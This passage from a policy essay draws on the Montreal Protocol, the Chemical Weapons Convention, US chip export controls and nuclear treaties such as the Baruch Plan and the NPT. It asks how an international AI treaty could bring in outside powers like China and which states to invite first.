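The negotiators used an accounting rule for exports. The treaty measured a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party therefore counted as consuming 100 tonnes, not 80, and had to fit the full amount within its own limit.

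Members could lift the import bans for a non-party that fully met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. MacAskill's good standing would work in much the same way. But to get the exemption, the non-party had to follow the developed countries' timetable. Developing countries that joined and used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. A developing country below that threshold therefore got easier terms by joining than by complying from outside.

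### China's and India's objections

This grace period did not satisfy China or India, and it worried the treaty's members too. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) cites projections that growing use in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would raise CFC production to twice its 1986 level, even if all four followed the treaty's rules. Members made and used over 90% of the chemicals in 1990, but most future growth would come from non-members.

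Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* and found that Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the ozone treaty. The chemical industry ministry worried about the CFC factories it had just built. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to switch. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because treaty members would otherwise not buy Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs. The ministries eventually agreed that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

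India's objections were more political. Indian officials thought developed countries should pay to repair the damage they had caused. India also feared depending on substitutes that foreign companies controlled, which critics called "green imperialism". About two-thirds of India's users were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and the government did not know how to find them all, let alone regulate them.

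### The London bargain

The members met China's and India's main demands in London in June 1990. They created an interim Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs developing countries would face in giving up the chemicals, and strengthened the treaty's promises to transfer technology. They also gave developing countries more voting power. The treaty lets members tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds even those who voted against it. Under the original rules, that majority had to represent at least half of all consumption, which favoured rich countries. The London amendment replaced this condition with a majority of developed members and a majority of developing members, according to DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. Developing countries could therefore block any tightening that most of them opposed. They also received seven of the fourteen seats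 on the Fund's executive committee.

The money depended partly on who joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers became members, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The Fund's terms of reference, in UNEP's *Annex IV*, set a budget of $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties", without naming the countries. At the London meeting, India's representative said the original text had discriminated against developing countries but the new one met many of their concerns. She and China's representative promised to recommend it to their governments.

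China acceded to the treaty and its London amendment on 14 June 1991, and India followed on 19 June 1992, according to UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009). A few days after China's accession, UNEP's executive director told the members that it meant raising the Fund to $200 million, and they agreed (Hansard, 1991). In December 1992, a British minister referred to a $240 million fund (Hansard, 1992). The reserve therefore seems to have been $40 million for each country. The members committed this extra money in advance but had to provide it only if the holdouts joined.

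Rich countries were slower to pay. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) states that the Fund had received only $12.7 million by June 1991. *The phase continues* (Sharma 1995) reported that India had received just over $10 million by mid-1995, although its phase-out was expected to cost the Fund about $2 billion. Zhao and Ortolano mention experts who believed that rich countries slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. The Fund's budget rose to $510 million for 1994 to 1996, but an outside power could still reasonably ask an AI treaty's members to put the money in a bank before it joins.

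### Whether money, trade bans or substitutes mattered most

The timing suggests that aid did more than the trade ban to bring China and India in. Both knew about the trade rules from 1987, and the ban on importing the chemicals from outsiders applied from January 1990, but neither joined until the members had promised aid. Pfluger concludes that payments were the dominant reason for both, and Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund a driving force in China's decision.

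The trade ban still mattered because it gave China's refrigerator makers a reason to argue for joining. The more damaging ban, on products containing CFCs, was also getting closer. The members were due to discuss the proposed product list on 19 June 1991, five days after China acceded. Pfluger thinks India joined both to get the aid and to avoid the sanctions. The evidence is not enough to separate the effects of aid and sanctions, since no comparable country faced only one of them.

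The initial sums were also too small to explain much by themselves. Forty million dollars over three years came to about three and a half cents per Chinese citizen. The promise to cover the extra cost of switching was more valuable, because it reduced the risk that joining would slow economic growth.

Substitutes made that promise affordable. In October 1986, the American manufacturer DuPont announced that alternatives to the main CFCs could be on sale within five years, given the right incentives. According to the OECD, American industries later gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than many had predicted. DeSombre notes that some of the largest CFC producers also developed the replacements, so stricter rules created a market for their new products. American firms expected strict national laws anyway and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits.

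From this evidence, I think the promise of money best explains when China joined, but cheap substitutes best explain why a deal was possible at all. A country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. AI has no such substitute for everything governments want from it. Supervised models could provide medical tools and translation, but there is no harmless way to give a general a decisive advantage.

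The bargain also had to continue after accession. China missed its own voluntary targets for 1996, then met the treaty's freeze on CFCs in 1999. It did not accept the 1992 amendment until April 2003, mainly because farmers lacked tested alternatives to the pesticide methyl bromide. According to Zhao and Ortolano, China needed aid to test the alternatives before it ratified, but could not get most of that aid until it had ratified. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by paying for trials before a country accepts a new limit.

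### Trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Many ingredients of these weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so the treaty sorts them into lists, called schedules, and restricts trade in each differently.

| List | Typical contents | Trade with non-parties |
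|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents such as sarin, with few peaceful uses | Banned from the start |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients with some industrial uses | End-use certificates for three years, then a ban from April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |

The three-year delay gave governments time to join before their companies lost customers, and it gave those companies a deadline to cite when lobbying their legislators. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade group, had helped negotiators design the inspection rules and supported ratification. It warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in sales. That was only about 1% of the roughly $60 billion of chemicals they exported each year, but it gave an industry facing new inspections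 a reason to ask the Senate to accept them.

Opponents argued that the treaty would bind honest countries while others cheated or stayed out. They wanted the United States to wait until Russia, China and several hostile states had ratified. The Senate removed those conditions and approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. The trade argument helped, but so did support from military leaders and an earlier decision to destroy the US stockpile. By waiting, Washington would also have missed the chance to help set up the new inspection agency.

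China deposited its ratification on 25 April, the same day as the United States. Its legislature had approved the treaty almost four months earlier, so China may well have been waiting for the United States. Russia ratified on 5 November. It had declared the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes, and worried about the cost of destroying it. The United States and other countries later paid part of that cost. The sequence suggests that great powers watched each other's decisions at least as closely as the trade rules. An AI treaty could fail to start if its founders each waited for the others, and the American senators were right to drop the condition.

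By 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties. Israel had signed but not ratified it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's presumed nuclear weapons, and more than twenty-five years of a ban on some chemical imports have not changed its position. Syria joined in 2013 only after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes, and international investigators later found that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons again. Trade limits have worked best on governments that valued chemical exports more than chemical weapons. They would be much less likely to sway a great power that sees AI as essential to its defence.

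### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus tested whether trade penalties could solve free-riding on climate policy. Members of his club would set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum. They would charge the same percentage tariff on every import from a non-member, regardless of how much pollution making it caused. A uniform tariff avoids arguments about the carbon content of millions of products, and it penalizes countries for staying out rather than for any particular export.

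He divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs from 0 to 10% with minimum carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. Without a tariff, the club collapsed. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff left some regions out. Modest tariffs could therefore support modest limits on emissions, but stricter limits needed tariffs that might be too large for governments to use.

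In the model, a small tariff also benefits the members by improving their terms of trade, which makes the threat believable. Chip bans lack that advantage. When Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to allow the club's tariffs and prohibit retaliation against them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, had already warned that potent trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy. Hagen and Schneider (2021), in *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, allowed outsiders to retaliate and found that retaliation could undermine a small coalition, but that sanctions still helped hold a large one together. Governments have contested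 much gentler measures. Russia challenged the European Union's carbon border charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, months before importers had to start paying it.

The size of the coalition is therefore critical for AI. If Washington and Beijing both led the treaty, an outsider would have few markets or suppliers left. If China stayed out, the treaty's members would be starting a trade fight with the world's largest exporter of goods.

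### What chip export controls have done to China

The closest test of such penalties in AI began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. There is good evidence that this slowed Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. China's small share of the world's AI computing power is further evidence, although nobody knows what it would have been without the controls.

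The controls did not stop China from making very good models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first American rules. A treaty would need much tighter controls to keep an outsider below a fixed limit.

The case that the controls hastened China's self-reliance is also strong, but people often overstate it. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so Beijing already wanted independence. The controls changed demand from Chinese companies, which had mostly preferred Nvidia, by giving them a reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve its software.

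Events after April 2025 show how hard it can be to restore that dependence. In July the United States agreed to allow H20 sales again, but Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an interest in blaming the controls, but by then China had refused some of the chips the United States was willing to sell. Chinese companies still wanted better chips, and after President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December, Reuters reported that they had ordered more than two million for 2026.

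Huawei's chips were still scarce in 2026, so the loss of foreign chips continued to hurt China. The controls have probably both delayed Chinese AI and made later threats to withhold chips less effective. Founders should weigh these effects according to how soon they expect dangerous AI. The delay could matter far more than the lost leverage if dangerous AI is three years away, but if it is fifteen years away, the founders could face an outsider with its own chip industry and little reason to accept their terms.

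Restrictions on access to AI models have been easier to get around than restrictions on chips. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Alibaba and other Chinese companies offered OpenAI's customers help and free credits to switch to their own services. Treaty members could withhold a better model than any available in China, but only while they had one.

China has also retaliated. After President Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, it restricted exports of several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them, and some car factories abroad had to stop production. The United States restricted exports of chip-design software in May, then lifted those restrictions in July as part of a deal that included rare earths. In October China announced much wider mineral controls in response to an American rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both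 governments suspended these measures for a year after Trump and Xi met. Beijing had used its own hold over rare-earth supplies to loosen American technology controls. In 1990, by contrast, its main threat to the ozone treaty's members was to make more CFCs.

The American controls also differed from the ozone ban because China could not end them by accepting limits. Washington wanted to preserve its lead in AI, and Beijing had no treaty to join in exchange for chips. The controls therefore show how China reacts to losing access to chips, but not whether it would accept inspections to regain it. An AI treaty could state the conditions for regaining access together with the date of any ban, as the ozone treaty did.

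The ozone Fund's payments would be harder to copy. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, the Fund's first three-year budget of $240 million would buy fewer than 8,000 chips. A government would want far more than that to give up a serious AI programme, and treaty members would have to pay even though it kept the engineers and factories it needed to start again.

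## Nuclear treaties: refusal, waiting and late entry

China and India could give up CFCs without fearing for their safety, so nuclear treaties are a better guide to how a great power reacts when a treaty would limit something it thinks it needs to survive. The Soviet Union refused a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control. France and China refused the 1963 test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then joined the NPT in 1992. India has never joined the NPT.

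### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's appointee to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the terms on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no great power could use its UN veto to escape it.

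Most of the design came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had drafted for the State Department that March. They thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating, so they wanted an international body to do the dangerous work itself. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written partly with AI in mind, describes how Baruch made the plan more hawkish. He added the punishments and the ban on vetoes, and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

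The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would give up its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His draft treaty would ban atomic weapons at once and require their destruction within three months of taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the Security Council, with its vetoes, would oversee the rest. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm without any reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

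Several prominent Americans thought Baruch was wrong to concentrate on the veto. Dean Acheson at the State Department and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Taking away the Soviet veto would not have made a war with the Soviet Union any less terrible. Similarly, MIRI's draft lets members take protective actions without the Security Council's approval, but that would not make a war with a great power any less terrible.

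The commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council. Debate continued into 1948, although the plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history on the US Department of Energy's website.

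### Why Moscow saw permanent inferiority in an equal offer

The plan would have bound every country, including the United States. If both sides had kept their word, the Soviet Union would have begun by revealing its uranium deposits and the state of its research. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, said these secrets were the only two things the Soviet Union had to bargain with, and that the United States wanted to see them before deciding whether to continue. The same information could have helped American bombers find their targets.

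The Authority would then have taken over the Soviet programme before the Soviets had produced a bomb. Finally, the United States would have scrapped its weapons, but its engineers would still have known how to make them. If the arrangement had broken down at any point, the United States could have rebuilt its arsenal much faster than the Soviet Union could have built its first bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the first stage a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away after that stage, having given up very little.

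Moscow also expected the United States to control the Authority in practice. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, said so in 1946, and the vote that December did not reassure him. In February 1947 Gromyko told the UN Security Council that the American proposals were "one-sided" and aimed at a monopoly for one country, according to the official record of its *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He called that aim an "illusion" because no country could keep such a monopoly forever. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly when it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

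Gromyko was less convincing when he argued that governments had already banned poison gas and could ban atomic weapons just as quickly. The gas agreement of 1925 banned use in war but let countries keep their stocks, so nobody had to disarm first. According to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet delegates later complained that the Americans had insisted on inspection until Moscow offered it, then decided it was not enough. The complaint was not quite fair, since Oppenheimer's group had doubted inspections from the start.

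Historians disagree about whether Washington wanted its offer to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the drafters of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report sincerely believed in it. They are less sure about Baruch, who refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and may also have wanted to protect the United States if the plan failed. The historian Shane Maddock is harsher, arguing that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating to make the Soviet Union look responsible for the failure. Truman did have a serious reason for caution. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

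A fairer offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Documents from Stalin's archive, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 he approved adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had reported that the Americans were attacking the proposal for not mentioning inspection. The change made the Soviet position easier to defend, but it is poor evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

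The order of steps would have alarmed Moscow even if every American involved had been sincere, and China would face the same problem under MacAskill's draft. Spreading the Authority's plants among several countries was a sensible answer to Moscow's fear, but Baruch warned that a country that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, instead of the several years it would take from nothing.

### The test ban of 1963

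The next agreement required much less. In July 1963 American and British negotiators went to Moscow hoping to ban all nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told them he would allow no inspections and withdrew an earlier offer of two or three, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The negotiators settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect most such tests from outside. Underground tests, which are harder to identify because they can be mistaken for earthquakes, remained legal.

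More than 100 countries signed the 1963 test ban treaty within months, but France and China refused. The United States and the Soviet Union had each carried out hundreds of tests by then, while France had carried out fewer than ten and China none. A ban starting in 1963 would have preserved that difference. In 1961, Luo Ruiqing, the chief of China's general staff, had said that China would not let a test ban "cheat" it out of a nuclear arsenal, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014). Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud and called for a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, objected that the ban left the superpowers' existing arsenals untouched.

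The United States tried something close to an accession offer with France. During the talks, it drafted a message offering to discuss giving France nuclear information, which would have reduced the need for French tests. *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* (Smith, 1963) records that the American ambassador in Paris worried the wording was too vague. De Gaulle turned the idea down because he wanted a nuclear force that did not depend on the United States.

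Neither France's refusal nor China's led to a large rival treaty bloc. Albania and North Korea also stayed out, but most countries had no bomb to test and disliked radioactive fallout, so they lost nothing by signing. China had little to offer them instead, since Moscow had cut off technical assistance to its nuclear programme by late 1960. France recognised the communist government in Beijing in January 1964, but the two did not write a treaty of their own. China came closest to supporting a rival organisation in 1965, when Indonesia left the United Nations and Premier Zhou Enlai raised the possibility of setting up another one. The idea faded after the Indonesian army pushed President Sukarno from power, and Indonesia returned to the UN in 1966.

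Both countries eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere without joining the treaty. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 and moved its tests underground after 1974. Australia and New Zealand had sued it at the International Court of Justice, which ruled that France's public promises to stop were legally binding. China tested its hydrogen bomb in 1967 and held its last atmospheric test in 1980. An outsider that behaved like this could seek what MacAskill calls good standing, and a treaty's members might welcome it. But France and China accepted the limit only after they had carried out the tests that mattered most to them. The equivalent in AI would be a power that agreed to stop large training runs once it had trained the model it wanted.

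### American plans to stop China's bomb

China's leaders wanted the bomb because of their confrontations with the United States in the 1950s, especially the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1955. In 1956 Mao told the Politburo that China needed it "if we don't want to be bullied", as Burr recounts. Fear of an American attack helped start the programme, and American officials later considered attacking it.

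President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending covert raiding parties, and his aides discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that a White House meeting on the test ban in June 1963 touched on an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that the government's published record of the meeting omitted the passage. Kennedy also had his envoy sound out Khrushchev about China that July, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had military action in mind.

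By 1964 opinion had turned against a strike. A State Department study that April concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks". It also warned that bombers could miss important sites and that Beijing would continue its weapons programme. On 15 September President Johnson and his senior advisers tentatively rejected an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, but left open the possibility of acting with Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. China tested its first bomb on 16 October, which the CIA had not expected until at least 1965.

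Besides getting the date wrong, American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and focused on a reactor at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which they knew about but thought could not yet have produced enough. An attack on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact. Spies looking for a secret AI project could make a similar mistake, because a data centre's size does not reveal what its owners are training there.

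Forecasts of China's behavior varied just as widely. Researchers at the RAND Corporation expected it to stay cautious. A Pentagon office predicted that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. In 1980 China was only just carrying out full-range tests of a missile that could reach most of the United States. The restraint of 1964 looks wise in hindsight, but mainly because China used its new weapons to deter attacks.

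### The place the NPT kept for China and France

China's nuclear programme was Washington's main reason for wanting a wider treaty. In late 1963 the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, said that China accounted for 95% of the American interest in a non-proliferation agreement. Officials expected that China's neighbours, above all India, might want bombs too. The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

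The treaty allows states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to keep their weapons. These nuclear-weapon states must not help other states get nuclear weapons, and they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections. France had tested in 1960 and China in 1964, so both qualified as nuclear-weapon states, although neither had signed.

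| | First test | What joining the NPT required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | February 1960 | Keep its weapons, help nobody else get them | Joined in August 1992 |
| China | October 1964 | Keep its weapons, help nobody else get them | Joined in March 1992 |
| India | May 1974 | Give up its weapons | Stayed out, received a trade exemption in 2008 |

The cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened, so no government could rush to test a bomb in time to qualify. An AI treaty that let members keep what they had already trained would also need a cut-off date in the past. If negotiators announced a date a year ahead, laboratories would have reason to start their largest possible training runs before then.

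China refused the place that the NPT reserved for it. Its press called the treaty a fraud that the United States and the Soviet Union had devised to preserve their dominance. Beijing also had no seat at the United Nations until 1971. Taiwan's government represented China there until then, and it signed the NPT in 1968.

France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the NPT. It said it would not sign but would behave in this field exactly like the states that did, and it mostly kept to the letter of that promise. Under the promise, France could still interpret the rules as generously as some members did. In the 1970s it sold Iraq a reactor and agreed to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, both under international inspection, as the treaty's export rules required. The plant worried the United States so much that France abandoned the deal in 1978.

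China made no such promise, and its absence did more harm. In the early 1980s it reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium, which the NPT would have forbidden, although Beijing denies helping Pakistan to build weapons. China's long delay in joining was therefore harmful, even though this is the most favourable precedent for patience.

### India and the exemption of 2008

India objected to the NPT's two classes of state from the beginning. It had fought a war with China in 1962, and the treaty would have let China keep its bomb while India promised never to build one. In 1974 India tested a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 1992 they agreed to stop selling reactors and fuel to any country the NPT did not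 recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, unless it accepted inspections of all its nuclear facilities.

The restrictions hurt India's power stations, which ran short of uranium, but India tested more bombs in 1998. By then the United States wanted India as a partner, partly as a counterweight to China. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a deal, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its rule. India promised to put 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors under inspection, tighten its export controls and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It kept its weapons and did not join the NPT.

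Supporters argued that the exporters had gained inspections at 14 reactors, while decades of refusing to trade had not disarmed India. Critics replied that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Pakistan demanded equal treatment, and China later supplied it with more reactors. Both sides had a point, but if the exemption was meant to limit Indian weapons, it was a poor deal, because eight reactors stayed outside inspection. India received many of the benefits of membership without accepting the central limit. Those terms are more generous than MacAskill's version of good standing.

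### Why China and France joined in 1992

France announced in June 1991 that it would join, and China followed in August. The privileged status on offer had not changed since 1968, so it cannot explain the timing, though the two states probably would not have joined without it. India was also affected by the end of the Cold War and faced stricter export rules than France or China, but it stayed out. The comparison is imperfect because India had two hostile neighbours with nuclear programmes, but it suggests that pressure alone does not persuade a state to give up weapons it has already built.

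The end of the Cold War made it harder to object to the NPT as a joint scheme of the United States and the Soviet Union, since the two were no longer competing for control of the world. Joining also gave France and China a vote at the 1995 conference on whether to extend the treaty. It changed little in practice for France, which had claimed for 23 years to behave like a member.

China had more diplomatic damage to repair. Western governments had imposed sanctions after the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and some members of the US Congress wanted to make normal trade terms depend partly on China's arms exports. In April 1991 news broke that China was secretly building a reactor in Algeria. Japan, a large source of aid, said that month that it would consider whether recipients were developing weapons of mass destruction. By August, France's announcement had left China as the only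 permanent member of the Security Council still planning to stay out. When the Japanese prime minister visited that month, China's premier, Li Peng, announced the decision to join.

Trade and reputation therefore explain China's timing better than any change in its view of nuclear weapons. The two are hard to separate because the same governments controlled the trade and judged the reputation, and the records of China's own discussions remain closed. The treaty required little of either China or France. Both continued underground testing until 1996, and China has since greatly enlarged its arsenal. Their accession is good evidence that a great power will join late if the treaty protects what it already has, but it provides little evidence about whether such a power would accept a cap.

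### Why an AI treaty may not be able to wait

The NPT's members could wait 24 years for China to join because building the bomb first did not give a country a lasting advantage. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in four years. A country that can still strike back after a surprise attack gains relatively little from thousands of extra warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off at this point, but they see no obvious plateau for AI. China deterred the United States and the Soviet Union with a far smaller arsenal than theirs, so it had time to change its mind about the treaty.

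Advanced AI might level off in the same way. If several countries had systems of similar strength and none could disarm the others, a reserved place and a long wait could work again. But a 24-year wait would be far too long if one country could use AI to keep extending its lead, or if a single project could cause a global catastrophe. More efficient training methods would also undermine the treaty's computing limits long before 24 years had passed.

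An AI treaty could still borrow the NPT's most attractive term, which let some states keep what they already had. MIRI's draft already lets parties keep using their existing models, and the founders could promise an outside power the same treatment for anything it trained before a fixed date. The NPT's offer to China could stay open for decades because it still made sense as China's arsenal grew. But with each year that an AI power stayed outside and kept training, the founders would have to choose between letting it keep a more dangerous model and asking it to give up something it already had, as India would have had to do to join the NPT.

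## Whom to invite first, and what inclusion costs

The longer an AI power trains models outside a treaty, the harder it becomes to bring in, so the founders have to decide early whom to invite first. They could start with the democracies, with the United States and China, with middle powers, or with every state at once.

### Four orders of invitation

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued for starting with democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares a country that is three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Because a lead matters that much, he wants democracies to hold it. Members of his coalition would share chips and chipmaking machines, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, while denying the hardware to adversaries. They would admit less like-minded countries in steps, and ideally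 the whole world would join. Starting with democracies is attractive mainly because it is fast. Allies with similar laws can agree on strict rules fairly quickly, and they already control much of the chip supply.

Amodei names China only when he calls for tighter controls on selling it chips and chipmaking equipment. He doesn't bar it from joining, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression and limit their own governments' use of AI. The Chinese Communist Party could not meet those conditions without changing how it governs. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since his company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers. Anthropic has argued separately that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A secure lead might help with that, but it would also give the country that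 holds it less reason to share anything.

Some governments may dislike a values test even if they could pass it. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts clubs of like-minded states, which stay small to stay cohesive, with bodies that recruit widely and accept thin rules. China's organisation is the second kind, and is betting that many states will prefer it to a body "that asks them to be the right kind of state".

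Members of a democratic coalition would also have to trust the United States to keep sharing. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) points out that the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models only a day after Amodei's essay.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) replied to Amodei with two objections to a closed group. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition, and states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. He cites the NPT and its inspectors as institutions built for rivals as well as friends, but the NPT operated for 22 years without China and France. Ryan never mentions China, so he doesn't say what would persuade Beijing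 to admit inspectors.

MIRI would first invite the United States and China, the two strongest rivals, because most frontier development takes place there and a halt would fail if either stayed out. Scher and colleagues say that the agreement must accommodate both countries' strategic interests. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also concede that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though fewer than they expect without it. A weakness of this approach is that other countries may see the agreement as a private bargain between the two powers, much as Beijing saw the NPT.

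The activist Rufo Guerreschi has moved from inviting every state to starting with these two. His website's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, written in 2024, criticised a US-led coalition "pitched against" China and dozens of other states. It proposed an assembly that any state could join at any stage, with votes initially weighted by population and GDP. The first seven states to join would receive temporary economic and political advantages. It called American and Chinese participation crucial for safety, but said other states could begin without them and build a shared AI laboratory costing at least $15 billion.

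By early 2026 Guerreschi was raising money for a campaign to persuade President Trump to lead a treaty with Xi. He now argues that even a perfect treaty signed by 100 nations would not matter without the United States and China, and that Xi is unlikely to accept a treaty led by others. He infers from Xi's calls for global AI governance that Trump is the main obstacle. That inference is too hopeful, because China has also rejected a slowdown.

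Middle powers could instead form a coalition to pressure both superpowers. They have less to lose from a halt, since few expect to win a race, and several control essential parts of the chip supply chain. In one design, the agreement takes effect once its members have 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and South Korea together have more than a quarter of the output but only about 9% of the population, so they would need India or several of the largest developing countries to join.

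This design treats the United States and China alike, penalizing whichever crosses an agreed line. As the coalition grows, either could isolate the other by joining first. Supporters of a European start also warn that a coalition that helped the United States gain a large lead could provoke Beijing into dangerous escalation. The plan has to work before either superpower believes superintelligence is close, because a superpower that believed this might accept complete economic isolation for the chance to win.

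Inviting everyone at once gives the treaty the best claim to legitimacy and avoids creating a class of late joiners, but it could produce a strict text that the important states ignore. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, compares a possible UN treaty on AI to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. He would prefer a binding treaty with fewer members that others join over time.

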